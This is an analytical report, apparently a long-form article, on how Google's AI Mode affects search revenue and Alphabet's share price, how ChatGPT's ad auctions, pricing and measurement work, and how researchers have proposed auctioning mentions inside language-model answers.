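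Google may also gain "incremental" queries while losing the original search. The shopper from the first section, for example, asks AI Mode four questions instead of typing one search, which adds three queries but completely replaces the old search. Google breaks even if the four questions together earn what the one search did, which requires an *f* of only 0.25.

### The fall in Alphabet's shares

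On October 29, 2026, the day after the results, Alphabet's Class A shares fell 12.6% to $283.82. Rijo reports that this was their worst day since the company began trading in 2004 and puts the loss in market value at $482 billion. Fortune's *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026) reports that four out of five companies in the S&P 500 rose that day, so the fall wasn't part of a general market decline.

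Miller (2026), in *Google parent Alphabet suffers nearly $500B Wall Street wipeout*, attributes the fall in Alphabet's shares mainly to investors' worries about spending on AI, though many people saw it as a reaction to AI Mode. Alphabet's capital spending had more than doubled in a year, to $51.4 billion for the quarter. That left a cash shortfall of $9.1 billion, when analysts had expected about $2.7 billion.

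Search revenue was about $1.6 billion, or around 2.5%, below forecasts. The same shortfall every quarter would total $6.4 billion a year, and the company's market value fell by 75 times that annual amount. Either investors expected the shortfall to get far worse, or they sold mostly for other reasons.

A few days later, several websites reported that Google was testing a search bar without its AI Mode button, and one linked the test to the share price. The reports all relied on one user's screenshot, and that user still had AI Mode in other browser sessions. Google was also expanding advertising in AI Mode, so the screenshot is weak evidence that Google was backing away from it.

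### Will the gap last?

Part of the gap exists because Google doesn't yet show advertisements in AI Mode everywhere. For example, if AI Mode earned 6 cents a query in countries where it carries advertisements, and half of its queries came from countries where it doesn't, the average would be 3 cents. Google could raise that average just by showing advertisements in more countries. It extended them to ten more in the week of the results, which should raise average revenue per query, though by less than the number of countries suggests if most of them are poorer advertising markets than the United States.

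Schindler also expects the gap to narrow because many AI Mode queries are "upper funnel", meaning they come early in a purchase. Somebody who asks which floors suit a damp basement may be a month away from buying one. If that person later searches for a flooring company by name in ordinary search and clicks an advertisement, Google records the revenue under ordinary search, not AI Mode. But advertisers usually pay less to reach people this early, so AI Mode may continue to earn less per query.

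Forrester thinks AI Mode will slow growth for longer than the other causes. Exchange rates change direction and the World Cup is over, but AI Mode gets bigger every quarter because Google promotes it. Forrester acknowledges that he may be biased because he runs a company that measures how visible brands are in AI answers.

His argument depends on advertising in AI Mode improving more slowly than AI Mode grows. Average revenue per query, compared with a world in which every query earns the ordinary rate, is 1 − *m*(1 − *f*), where *m* is AI Mode's share of all queries. The figures in this table are invented:

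| | AI Mode's share (*m*) | Its earnings relative to ordinary search (*f*) | Average revenue per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10% | 0.5 | 95% |
| Year 2 | 20% | 0.5 | 90% |
| Year 3, no improvement | 30% | 0.5 | 85% |
| Year 3, better advertising | 30% | 0.7 | 91% |

If advertising in AI Mode doesn't improve, revenue per query falls by more than 5% a year while people switch, then stays at that lower level once they stop. If *f* rises to 0.7 in the third year, revenue per query starts to recover even though AI Mode is still growing.

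The gap will probably narrow, because Google has barely begun to sell advertisements in much of AI Mode, and it has already found ways to make money from cheap clicks on phones. The gap may never close completely, but if a conversation takes several queries to do the work of one search, Google needn't earn less per purchase. If growth in paid clicks has slowed mainly because AI Mode has few advertisements, it should pick up again in 2027 as Google adds more. If it keeps slowing even where AI Mode carries plenty of advertising, Google will have a more serious problem than missing advertisements.

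### Advertising on partners' sites

Rijo reports that Google showed 14% fewer ads on its partners' websites and apps in the third quarter of 2026, but the average price per ad shown rose 14%. Over the first nine months of the year, the number of ads shown fell 11% and the price rose 11%.

Revenue from this business rose 1.4% to $7.45 billion, after falling by about 4% in the first quarter. A 14% fall in volume and a 14% rise in price would together reduce revenue by 2% (0.86 × 1.14 = 0.98), so those two figures probably don't cover all of the revenue.

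Lost visits from search may partly explain the fall in volume. Revenue from AdSense, which places ads on websites, shrank, while revenue from AdMob, which places them in mobile apps, grew. This fits the explanation because apps depend much less on visits from search.

But the same figures would result if people spent more time in apps, or if publishers gave more of their space to Google's competitors. Google could also have stopped filling its least valuable spaces. If the missing 14% of advertisements had sold for about a seventh of the average price, and the rest kept their old prices, the average would rise by 14% without any advertiser paying more. Alphabet doesn't break the fall down by cause, so the fall can't be used to measure what AI answers have cost publishers.

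## How advertisers buy space beside ChatGPT's answers, and what they get

OpenAI sells the space below ChatGPT's answers by auction, as Google does with its results pages, but advertisers describe the conversations they want to reach instead of bidding on keywords. The first ads appeared in February 2026, and by early December they were bringing in revenue at a rate of $3 billion a year. Advertisers' results look much weaker than that growth suggests, and no advertiser appears to have published a controlled test of whether the ads produce sales that wouldn't have happened anyway.

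### From a conversation to a shortlist

Suppose someone on ChatGPT's free plan is preparing for a first camping trip with two small children. They expect rain, have $300 to spend on a tent, and ask ChatGPT what to look for.

OpenAI first checks whether a user is eligible to see advertisements. Its help page for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*, excludes everyone on the Plus, Pro and business plans, as well as accounts that seem to belong to people under 18. That leaves adults on the free plan and on Go, the cheapest subscription. OpenAI also aims to keep advertisements away from conversations on sensitive subjects.

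A camping shop that wants to advertise in ChatGPT writes a context hint, a short description of the conversations where its products would be relevant, such as "parents choosing a first family tent". It can't buy the word "tent" itself. The hint can be up to 280 characters long, according to *LLM Ads Explained* (2026). OpenAI treats it as guidance and doesn't promise a place in any particular conversation. OpenAI also considers the advertisement's headline and text, the page it links to and, if the user has turned on personalization, some signals from the user's other activity in ChatGPT.

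This gives advertisers less control than Google's exact keywords do. The shop never sees the conversations in which its advertisement appeared, so it has to judge a hint by the total clicks and sales that follow. Some advertisers can also list phrases they want to avoid.

In October 2026 OpenAI explained how its system finds ads that fit a conversation. The system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so that texts about similar things get similar lists.

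Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the idea. If the first number measures how much a text is about the outdoors and the second how much it is about money, the camping conversation might be (0.9, 0.3), an advertisement for tents (0.8, 0.2) and an advertisement for mortgages (0.1, 0.9). Multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the results gives 0.78 for the tents and 0.36 for the mortgages, so the tents are the closer match. An index of embeddings lets the system find close matches quickly, without comparing the conversation with every advertisement OpenAI has.

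A language model trained for this job also reads the conversation and nominates candidates. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) notes that the model interprets what the user wants over several turns. If the parent mentioned two messages earlier that the family has no sleeping bags, the model could nominate a shop that sells them, even though the latest question is only about tents.

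The system then checks whether each candidate is eligible, how relevant it is and how likely people are to engage with it. Other filters apply OpenAI's policies and the advertiser's targeting, so a shop that advertises only to people in Canada would be excluded if this family lives in Ohio. They also remove duplicates and advertisers that have spent their budget.

An auction, not the language model, picks the winning advertisement and sets its price. The system can still drop the winner if it seems inappropriate or arrives too late. Otherwise the advertisement appears below the answer, after a neutral introduction written by another model, with the advertiser's name, logo, headline, text and picture. The advertising software runs separately from the software that writes the answer, so if the advertising software fails, the user still gets an answer and OpenAI loses only the advertising sale.

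### The auction for one conversation

OpenAI calls its auction "relevance-weighted" and "second-price" but doesn't publish the formula. If it works like the simple version of Google's auction, each advertiser's score is its bid multiplied by its expected click rate. Suppose three advertisers reach the auction for the camping conversation (all figures invented):

| Advertiser | Maximum bid per click | Expected click rate | Score |
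|---|---|---|---|
| Tent shop | $4 | 1.2% | 0.048 |
| Campervan hire | $5 | 0.8% | 0.040 |
| Grocery delivery | $3 | 0.5% | 0.015 |

The tent shop wins although the campervan company bid more. It pays $3.33 per click (0.040 ÷ 1.2%), just enough to match the campervan company's score. On average, OpenAI earns 4 cents each time it shows the advertisement, which is a CPM (price per thousand impressions) of $40.

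If the campervan company has spent its daily budget, the tent shop has to beat only the grocery service. The price drops to $1.25 a click, and OpenAI earns 1.5 cents per showing. As in the earlier example of the specialist shoe shops, precise matching can leave too few rivals to keep the price up.

In July 2026 OpenAI began testing placements shared by more than one advertiser, according to MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT*. In the example, the campervan company would get the second place at $1.88 a click. This would earn OpenAI another 1.5 cents per showing, minus any revenue lost if some people clicked the second ad instead of the first.

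### What the advertiser pays for

Advertisers can pay for views or for clicks. They can also ask OpenAI to aim for conversions, such as purchases. OpenAI then tries to show the advertisement to people who are likely to buy, but under the usual terms it still charges for each click. If 100 people click at $3 each and nobody buys, the advertiser owes $300.

To find out who bought something, the shop adds OpenAI's pixel, a small piece of code that reports what visitors do after clicking an advertisement, to its website. i-SCOOP's *How ChatGPT decides which ads you see* lists the events the pixel can record, including orders, sales leads, page views, new subscriptions and free trials. The shop can also send these reports from its own computers through the Conversions API, which helps when a visitor's browser blocks the pixel.

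If the parent clicks on Monday and buys a tent on Thursday, the shop can report the order to OpenAI, which can credit it to Monday's click. The shop sees the total number of such orders but not the conversations that led to them.

### How prices have changed

When the pilot began, advertisers could buy ads only by the thousand impressions. TBPN Digest's *Eric Seufert* (2026), a summary of an interview with the advertising analyst, puts the launch price at $60 per thousand, with minimal targeting. Seufert compared the pilot with Netflix's first advertising, which was also basic and expensive, but he expected OpenAI to improve faster because it could track clicks and purchases.

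Advertisers soon paid much less. tokenfeed's *OpenAI wants ad money advertisers want basic tools first* puts the actual CPM at $15 to $25. That figure is second-hand, but The Information's *OpenAI Accelerates Ad Sprint With Meta Hires, Slashed Prices* also reports that OpenAI cut its prices.

On May 5, 2026, OpenAI introduced per-click bidding and an Ads Manager where businesses can sign up, set a budget and upload ads without talking to a salesperson. OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) also lists partners through which larger companies can buy ads, including the agency groups WPP, Omnicom, Publicis and Dentsu. OpenAI now suggests a starting maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click.

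To compare the two kinds of price, one needs to know how often people click. The State of Brand, citing Adweek, gives a click rate of about 0.91% for ChatGPT advertisements, against roughly 6.4% for Google search. At 0.91%, a thousand impressions produce 9.1 clicks:

| Price | Per thousand impressions | Per click |
|---|---|---|
| Launch price | $60 | $6.59 |
| Actual prices in the pilot | $15 to $25 | $1.65 to $2.75 |
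| Suggested maximum bids | $27 to $46 | $3 to $5 |

The last row is an upper limit, because the winner of a second-price auction usually pays less than it bid. A click in ChatGPT probably costs less than half what it did at the launch price, although the click rate may well have changed since advertisers reported it.

Selling clicks also moves risk from advertisers to OpenAI. OpenAI earns nothing from an advertisement that nobody clicks, so it has a much stronger reason to match advertisements well.

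OpenAI also created more ad space to sell in October 2026, when it introduced a larger format with pictures that can appear while ChatGPT is generating an image (OpenAI, *Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026). Schoon (2026), in *ChatGPT is adding new ads*, describes this as advertising in the processing time between prompts. People have little else to look at while they wait, and the ad doesn't take screen space from the answer.

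A month earlier, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents. A user who clicks on an ad can chat with an AI agent that the advertiser sponsors. The camping parent could ask the tent shop's agent the same questions, but that agent's job would be to sell tents.

According to MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026), OpenAI can now also edit advertisements by rewriting headlines, resizing pictures, translating text and changing the page a link leads to, but not all advertisers are comfortable with this.

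### From a small pilot to $3 billion a year

Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that OpenAI began testing ads on February 9 with some US users on the free and Go plans. By August 11, OpenAI had opened ChatGPT advertising in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Annualized run rate | Reach |
|---|---|---|
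| February 9 | – | Some US users |
| Late March | About $100 million | A small group of advertisers |
| August 31 | $1 billion | Tens of thousands of advertisers, more than 40 countries |
| October 21 | – | More than 100,000 advertisers to date, 89 countries |
| Before the holidays | $2 billion | – |
| After Cyber Monday (November 30) | $3 billion | – |

Sources disagree about the March figure. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took in more than $100 million in the first six weeks, while *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a study of sponsored recommendations, gives roughly $100 million as an annualized figure. The annualized figure is far more plausible, because $100 million in six weeks would put the annual run rate at about $870 million in March, leaving little growth in the five months before OpenAI announced $1 billion.

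The count of 100,000 advertisers includes everyone who has ever bought an advertisement. Some will have run a single test and left, as Best Buy seems to have done, so the number of active advertisers could be much smaller.

The $3 billion figure comes from OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) notes that Cyber Monday is an unusually busy day for advertising, so the pace may not last. Retailers bid more in late November because more people are ready to buy, and many cut their budgets in January. The $2 billion rate from before the holidays is probably a better guide to the underlying business.

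ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, so even the peak rate comes to $2.50 per user a year, or 21 cents a month (somewhat more if users on ad-free plans are excluded). In the earlier example, a company spends $1 a month on each free user and earns $10 from each subscriber, so one subscriber supports 10 free users. With 21 cents a month in advertising revenue from each free user, one subscriber would support nearly 13.

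Google's search revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $253 billion a year. At its peak, ChatGPT's advertising revenue ran at 1.2% of that rate.

OpenAI's 2026 advertising revenue will be much lower than its run rates. If the rate rose steadily between the published figures, reached $2 billion in mid-November and stays between $2 billion and $3 billion through December, the total will be $0.8 billion to $0.9 billion. That is about 2.5% of the $35 billion OpenAI expects from all its products this year. It is also far below the $2.4 billion in advertising revenue that OpenAI told investors to expect for 2026, if tokenfeed is right about the forecast. The same forecast puts 2027 advertising revenue at $11 billion, which would require OpenAI to average nearly four times its Cyber Monday rate.

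Some outside forecasters also expect rapid growth. Axios cites an eMarketer forecast that AI search will grow from 0.7% of US search advertising to 13.6% in 2029. In a market the size of 2025's, 13.6% would be about $15.5 billion, though OpenAI would share it with Google and Microsoft.

### How often advertisements appear, and who sees them

Estimates of how often ChatGPT shows an advertisement vary a lot. Robinson (2026), in *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses*, looked at more than 400,000 responses for the marketing company Evertune and found that about 13% had an advertisement below them in June. Prompts about games had the lowest rate, 6.7%. However, Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows*, reports that by September 47% of US desktop users' video gaming chats carried an advertisement.

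The two gaming figures may be compatible, because a chat usually contains several responses. If each response has a 6.7% chance of including an advertisement, independently of the others, a chat with nine responses has a 46% chance of containing at least one. The difference between the figures could reflect long chats, more advertising or both.

The most careful study of who sees the advertisements found them much less often. Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa conducted it with Ro Encarnación, published it in August, and discuss it in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (2026), an article for the Brookings Institution, a US research organization. The team set up 91 ChatGPT accounts that imitated users from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial make-up, a method known as a sock puppet audit.

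Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that the accounts held more than 127,000 conversations from 335 prompts and received 3,602 advertisements from 191 advertisers. That is fewer than three advertisements per 100 conversations. The rate depends heavily on the prompts a researcher chooses, so neither this figure nor Evertune's 13% necessarily describes what an ordinary user sees.

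Accounts from lower-income neighbourhoods were more likely to see advertisements. The odds of seeing one fell by 2% for each additional $1,000 in median household income. Over a difference of $20,000, the odds fall by about a third (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67), so if an account in the poorer neighbourhood had a 3% chance of seeing an advertisement in a conversation, one in the richer neighbourhood would have about a 2% chance.

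The researchers can't say why this happened. Advertisers may have targeted particular places, or the system may have predicted that some accounts were more likely to click. They don't conclude that OpenAI targets poorer people on purpose. They found no statistically significant difference by race, but warn that the sample was too small to rule out a difference.

Retail and information companies accounted for about 57% of the advertisements. Most ads promoted a company rather than a specific product, which is a little surprising because the main selling point of advertising in a conversation is that ads can be matched to what the user wants. The parent who described a $300 tent for wet weather would probably have seen an ad for a camping shop rather than a tent.

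MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) reports that 14.35% of the advertisements studied had no topical connection to the prompt, and that the share passed 50% for prompts about relationships and about news and politics. Few companies want to advertise beside those subjects, so a poorly matched advertisement may win the space because it has no competition. Personalization may explain other cases. An advertisement for tents below a question about the election could be well chosen if the user was planning a camping trip the day before.

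OpenAI has had trouble matching its supply of space to demand from advertisers. During the pilot, according to tokenfeed, it showed advertisements so rarely that companies couldn't spend the money they had committed, so it extended the pilot past March. It has also had space go unused. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* cites three people familiar with agreements that let advertisers bid through two companies that normally sell space on publishers' websites. Both problems can exist at once because a retailer's unspent budget doesn't help fill the space below a question about relationships.

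### What advertisers say they get

In OpenAI's best-known success story, an online shop earned three times what it spent on ChatGPT advertisements over 28 days. OpenAI chose the example and didn't name the shop.

DoubleVerify, a company that measures advertising, says that Weight Watchers paid 15.3% less than a benchmark for each new customer it got through ChatGPT. Rijo (2026), in *Weight Watchers' ChatGPT Ads CPA ran 15.3% below benchmark, DV says*, questions the undisclosed method. The saving means little without knowing what the benchmark was. DoubleVerify also has an interest in good results because it is developing a product with OpenAI.

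ChatGPT ads now account for over 1% of finance conversions at the company that owns BestMoney, a website that compares financial products (Constantin, 2026). That is respectable for such a new channel, but whether it is good value depends on whether the company also spends about 1% of its advertising budget on ChatGPT.

Many agencies are disappointed. MediaPost's *Data Reveals ChatGPT Ads Not Performing* (2026) says that campaigns have not performed as they expected, and MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) notes that agencies were complaining on LinkedIn days before OpenAI announced its $1 billion run rate. Spending can grow despite the complaints because a company may keep paying for a poor channel to learn how to use it before its competitors do. In AdNews' *Advertisers say ChatGPT Ads have closed the measurement gap* (2026), Robert Tadros, who runs the agency Impressive, says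 that "the upside is in being first, not being efficient".

Data from advertisers' websites support the agencies. Southern (2026), in *Google Search Ad Visits Out-Earned ChatGPT Ads In U.S*, reports that most advertisers saw no sales from US visits through ChatGPT advertisements. Von Hoffman reports average revenue of 89 cents per visit, which would mean a heavy loss at current prices. An advertiser that pays $3 a click would get back about 30 cents for each dollar it spends. If OpenAI's successful shop also paid $3, it must have taken in $9 per visit, about ten times the average.

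The average may understate the value of advertising on ChatGPT, for three reasons. It can miss people who click, leave and buy later on another device. It also undervalues ChatGPT for businesses such as insurers and builders, which want a phone call or an enquiry rather than an online order. And OpenAI sends automated programs to check the pages that advertisements link to. OpenAI doesn't charge for these visits, but warns that other companies' analytics software may count them as paid traffic. Because the programs never buy anything, any of their visits left in the data would lower the average.

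Chance could also explain why many advertisers saw no sales. Suppose a small shop spends $300 testing ChatGPT ads and gets 100 clicks at $3 each. If 1% of visitors typically buy, the shop has a 37% chance of making no sales (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). It may then conclude that the ads don't work, though a $300 test is too small to show that.

Cheap clicks can also be worse value than they seem. Osmundson (2026), in *ChatGPT Ads Are Growing Fast*, advises advertisers to base their decisions on sales and qualified leads, meaning enquiries from people who could plausibly become customers. A $1.50 click is half the price of a $3 click, but if the visitors it brings are only a quarter as likely to buy, each sale costs twice as much.

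### Why a high return doesn't show that advertising works

Return on ad spend is the revenue credited to an advertisement divided by the advertisement's cost. If the tent shop spends $1,000 and OpenAI's reports attribute $3,000 of orders to the advertisements, the return is 3. But some of those customers would have bought from the shop without the advertisement. They may already have known about the shop, or ChatGPT may have recommended it in the answer above the advertisement.

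If two thirds of the orders would have come in anyway, the advertisements added only $1,000 of sales. If the shop keeps 40 cents of each dollar after paying its suppliers for the tents, it spent $1,000 on advertising to earn $400. At that margin and a return of 3, five out of every six credited orders must be incremental (sales that wouldn't have happened without the advertisement) for the shop to break even.

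A system that gets better at finding likely buyers can make this worse. Someone who asks ChatGPT for the shop's opening hours is already very likely to buy there, so showing them its advertisement will appear to produce a high return but probably won't add any sales.

The reports can also understate an advertisement's effect. The parent might see the tent shop's name below an answer, not click, and search for it on Google a week later. Many companies credit a sale to the last advertisement the customer clicked, which in this case would be Google's. Hila Gil-Dotan, chief marketing officer of the company that owns BestMoney, told Constantin that advertisers should therefore measure "lift, not last click". Lift is the difference in sales between people who could see the advertisement and similar people who couldn't.

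Measuring lift requires an experiment. OpenAI would choose some eligible users at random, never show them the tent shop's advertisement, and compare what they bought from the shop with what the other eligible users bought. OpenAI is well placed to do this because it bought Statsig, which makes software for running experiments.

Such tests need a lot of people, because most who see an advertisement ignore it. Suppose that of every 100,000 people who might see the shop's advertisement, 50 would buy from it that month anyway. If 0.91% click and 1% of those buy, the advertisement adds 9 sales, so the test has to tell 59 sales from 50. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is:

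**16 × purchase rate ÷ (difference in purchase rate)²**

With an average purchase rate of 0.055% and a difference of 0.009 percentage points, the experiment needs 16 × 0.00055 ÷ 0.00009², or about 1.1 million people in each group. Showing one advertisement to each person in one group would cost about $27,000 at a CPM of $25, which a national retailer could easily afford but a shop with a $300 budget couldn't. OpenAI could solve the problem for small advertisers by running one experiment across thousands of them and publishing the average lift.

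### How Microsoft, Meta and Amazon use conversations

*LLM Ads Explained* describes how campaigns that companies already run with Microsoft can also appear in its assistant, Copilot. This gave Copilot many bidders from the start, so a conversation is less likely to have only one suitable advertiser and a very low price. OpenAI had to recruit its advertisers from scratch, but because they have to choose ChatGPT deliberately, growth in ChatGPT's advertising is better evidence of demand for ads in an assistant.

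Meta can make money from a conversation without showing an advertisement in it. In October 2025 it announced that it would use what people say to its assistant, Meta AI, to help choose the posts and advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram. The change took effect that December, though not in the European Union or the United Kingdom at first. If the parent had asked Meta AI about tents, the camping shop's advertisement could have appeared on Instagram that evening. An audit that counts advertisements below an assistant's answers would miss such advertisements.

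Amazon has shown sponsored products in Rufus, its shopping assistant, since 2024. People who ask Rufus about tents can buy one on the same site, so Amazon can connect an ad to a purchase without a tracking pixel on anyone else's website. But most of these people are already about to buy a tent, so Amazon's advertisers have even more reason than OpenAI's to ask how many of those sales they would have made without the ad.

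## How advertisements could be written into the answer itself

ChatGPT's advertisements sit below the answer and leave it unchanged. An assistant could instead mention a paying company within the answer itself, and since 2023 researchers have designed several auctions for selling such mentions. No major assistant appears to use one. *NaiAD* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes the auction designs as largely theoretical and reports that companies mostly attach separate advertisements to their answers. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI and Perplexity as examples of companies that leave the answer unchanged. Some of the auction designers, however, work at Google or Alibaba, which sell a great deal of advertising.

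### Why a sentence is harder to sell than a box

In an auction for a box below the answer, one company wins the box. But if a tent shop and a campervan company both want to influence the answer itself for the parent planning a camping trip, the assistant could recommend either company, both or neither, and it could give the tent shop a passing mention or three enthusiastic sentences. The platform has to decide whose message to include and how strongly to promote it, then work out what each company owes for the shared answer. It also has to keep the answer useful and deliver it quickly.

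A shop can say what a click is worth to it, but can't easily price every possible answer. It may also lose by staying out of the auction, because its rival could then get the recommendation.

### Bidding on the next word

A language model writes by repeatedly drawing the next word, or token, from a list of probabilities. Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, propose mixing the probabilities that different advertisers want. Each advertiser supplies a language model that writes the text it would like, plus a bid. The auction averages the models' probabilities, weighted by the bids:

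**probability of a word = (bid A × A's probability + bid B × B's probability) ÷ (bid A + bid B)**

Suppose the next word will be either "tent" or "campervan". The tent shop's model gives "tent" a probability of 80%, and the campervan company's model gives it 10%. If the tent shop bids 3 cents and the campervan company bids 1 cent, the combined probability of "tent" is 62.5%.

To choose the word, the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "tent" if the number is below 0.625. The tent shop then pays the lowest bid that would have produced the same word. If the number is 0.45, that bid is 1 cent. If the number is 0.05, the shop pays nothing, because "tent" would have appeared even with a bid of zero. The shop also pays nothing when "campervan" comes up.

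Dütting and colleagues prove that a higher bid never moves the word probabilities away from what the advertiser wants, and that an advertiser pays more only when they move closer. This is weaker than the usual proof that honest bidding is best, because the design assigns no value to individual words. The result also depends on how the auction averages the probabilities. If it averages their logarithms instead, a word that two advertisers both want to appear half the time can appear 56% of the time.

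The proof also assumes that the platform knows each advertiser's true model. A tent shop that supplied a model giving "tent" a probability of 100% would increase the combined probability to 77.5% without raising its bid.

The team tried the auction on a modified version of Google's Bard, with invented companies in Hawaii. The model wrote a sensible joint advertisement for an airline and a resort when the airline's share of the total bids was between 40% and 75%. With two competing places to stay, Gamma Hotel and Beta Resort, it mixed up the names when their bids were nearly equal, writing about a "Gamma Resort" and a "Beta Hotel". It also made up a 20% discount on flights and a free fourth night, although the prompts mentioned no offers.

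Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024) point out in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* that selling words one at a time creates another risk for advertisers. An airline could pay for every word of "For the cheapest flights to Hawaii, book via" and then lose the auction for the name that follows.

This takes a lot of computing because the platform needs every advertiser's model to work out the payments. A 200-token answer with ten advertisers takes 2,000 model runs instead of 200. *Online Advertisements with LLMs* (2023) adds that the platform and the advertisers would have to exchange information for every token.

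### Bidding for a passage

*Ad Auctions for LLMs via Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Hajiaghayi, Lahaie and colleagues, 2024) proposes auctioning a place for an advertisement in each passage of an answer. A passage can be a sentence, a paragraph or the whole answer. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system looks up relevant documents and gives them to a language model before it writes. Here the system looks up advertisements, an auction picks one, and the model writes a passage that mentions the winner and links to it.

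Each advertiser bids an amount per click. The platform estimates how relevant each advertisement is, and the design assumes that relevance is proportional to the click rate. The platform multiplies the bid by the relevance to get a score, as in the simple version of Google's auction, but it then multiplies each score by a random number, and the highest result wins. The random numbers are drawn so that an advertiser's chance of winning equals its share of the total score. The winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won with the same random numbers.

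The tent shop and the campervan company from the earlier ChatGPT example would fare as follows:

| | Tent shop | Campervan company |
|---|---|---|
| Bid per click | $4 | $5 |
| Expected click rate | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Score | 0.048 | 0.040 |
| Chance of winning the passage | 55% | 45% |
| Average price per click when it wins | $1.49 | $2.00 |
| Expected revenue for the platform | 0.97 cents | 0.73 cents |

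In one draw, the random numbers might be 2 for the tent shop and 1 for the campervan company. The tent shop wins by 0.096 to 0.040 and pays 0.040 ÷ (1.2% × 2), or $1.67 a click. The average price over all the draws that an advertiser wins is:

**bid × ((1 + *r*) × ln(1 + *r*) − *r*) ÷ *r*²**

Here *r* is the advertiser's score divided by its rivals' combined score (1.2 for the tent shop), and ln is the natural logarithm.

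Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove that honest bidding is always best. The random numbers don't depend on the bids, so each draw works like an ordinary second-price auction. An advertiser who bids more than a click is worth wins extra draws only when the price is too high, and one who bids less loses some draws that would have been profitable. The proof assumes that an advertisement's relevance doesn't depend on the earlier passages.

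The randomness gives every advertiser some chance of appearing, but it lowers the platform's revenue. In the example, the platform earns 1.7 cents per passage, compared with 4 cents when the tent shop always wins and pays $3.33 a click. More rivals would raise revenue only up to a point, because the formula implies that a winner pays less than half its bid on average, however many rivals it has. The researchers suggest that future work add minimum prices.

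The auction was tested in 500 runs on a request for books similar to *To Kill a Mockingbird*, with three-sentence answers. Holding a separate auction for each sentence sometimes put irrelevant advertisers into the answer. One answer recommended the novel *The Help* for its complex social issues, then compared these with the problems that users of "BrainChips technology" face. Choosing three advertisers at once and having the model place them in the answer produced smoother text but 36% less revenue.

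The measured gain in quality was small. Similarity to an answer without advertisements rose from 0.70 to about 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. This score compares embeddings, so it doesn't measure whether readers found the answer more useful.

The auction itself takes little computation because it finishes before the model starts writing. *LERA* (2026) argues that ordinary retrieval scores can be a poor guide to which advertisement should win, and adds a language model's estimate of relevance to the selection. This should improve the choice, but it adds back some computation.

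### Choosing among whole answers

Soumalias and his co-authors avoid selling pieces of an answer. Their auction, MOSAIC, generates about 20 complete replies and asks each advertiser what each reply is worth to it. An advertiser can also let its own language model supply the values. The auction then draws one reply, with probabilities proportional to:

**weight × e^(total value to advertisers ÷ τ)**

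A reply's weight is the probability that the assistant would have written it without advertising, divided by the probability that the model that generated the candidates would write it. The platform chooses τ (tau), and a higher τ gives the advertisers less influence.

Suppose there are only two candidate replies: a plain one with a weight of 1, and one that names both companies, with a weight of 0.2. The reply that names them is worth $1.50 to the tent shop and 50 cents to the campervan company, and the plain reply is worth nothing to either. Without advertising money, the reply with the names has a 17% chance of being chosen. If both companies take part, that chance rises to 60% when τ is $1, or 35% when τ is $2.

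Each company's payment depends on how much it changes the odds. Without the tent shop, the reply with the names would have a 25% chance when τ is $1. The payment rule leaves the tent shop an expected profit of τ × ln(0.75 + 0.25 × e^1.5), or about 62 cents. Its expected value from the draw is 60% of $1.50, or 89 cents, so it pays 27 cents. The campervan company changes the odds much less and pays 3 cents. These charges don't depend on the draw, so the tent shop pays 27 cents even if it doesn't appear in the answer.

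Soumalias and colleagues prove that honest reporting is each advertiser's best strategy, whatever the others report, even when the platform considers only a few candidate replies. This is an advantage over the standard Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, in which each winner pays for the loss its presence causes the others. VCG guarantees honesty only if the platform finds the best possible reply, and nobody can search every possible reply.

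The team tested MOSAIC with Meta's Llama 2 model on 50 questions, each with two invented advertisers. Generating twenty candidate answers brought the results close to the theoretical ideal, but took about five times as much computation as an ordinary answer. The platform can generate the candidates at the same time, so the user doesn't have to wait much longer.

The weight only partly protects users. It keeps the reply close to something the assistant might have written, but a plausible reply can still recommend the worse tent or contain mistakes. In one sample answer, an advertiser called InstaTune offered "apps, software, and games", although its description mentioned only musical instruments and learning aids.

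### Writing the answer first and selling the gaps

*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the assistant writes an answer without advertisements, and companies then compete for the gaps between its sentences or paragraphs. The platform inserts labelled advertisements that it has already checked word for word, so the model can't invent a discount, but it also can't adapt the advertisement to the conversation.

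Advertisers bid in advance on broad categories, which the researchers call genres, such as hotels or airlines. They don't bid on individual conversations, and they never see what the user wrote. At each gap, the platform estimates how likely each genre is to match what the user is thinking about, and multiplies the bids on that genre by that probability.

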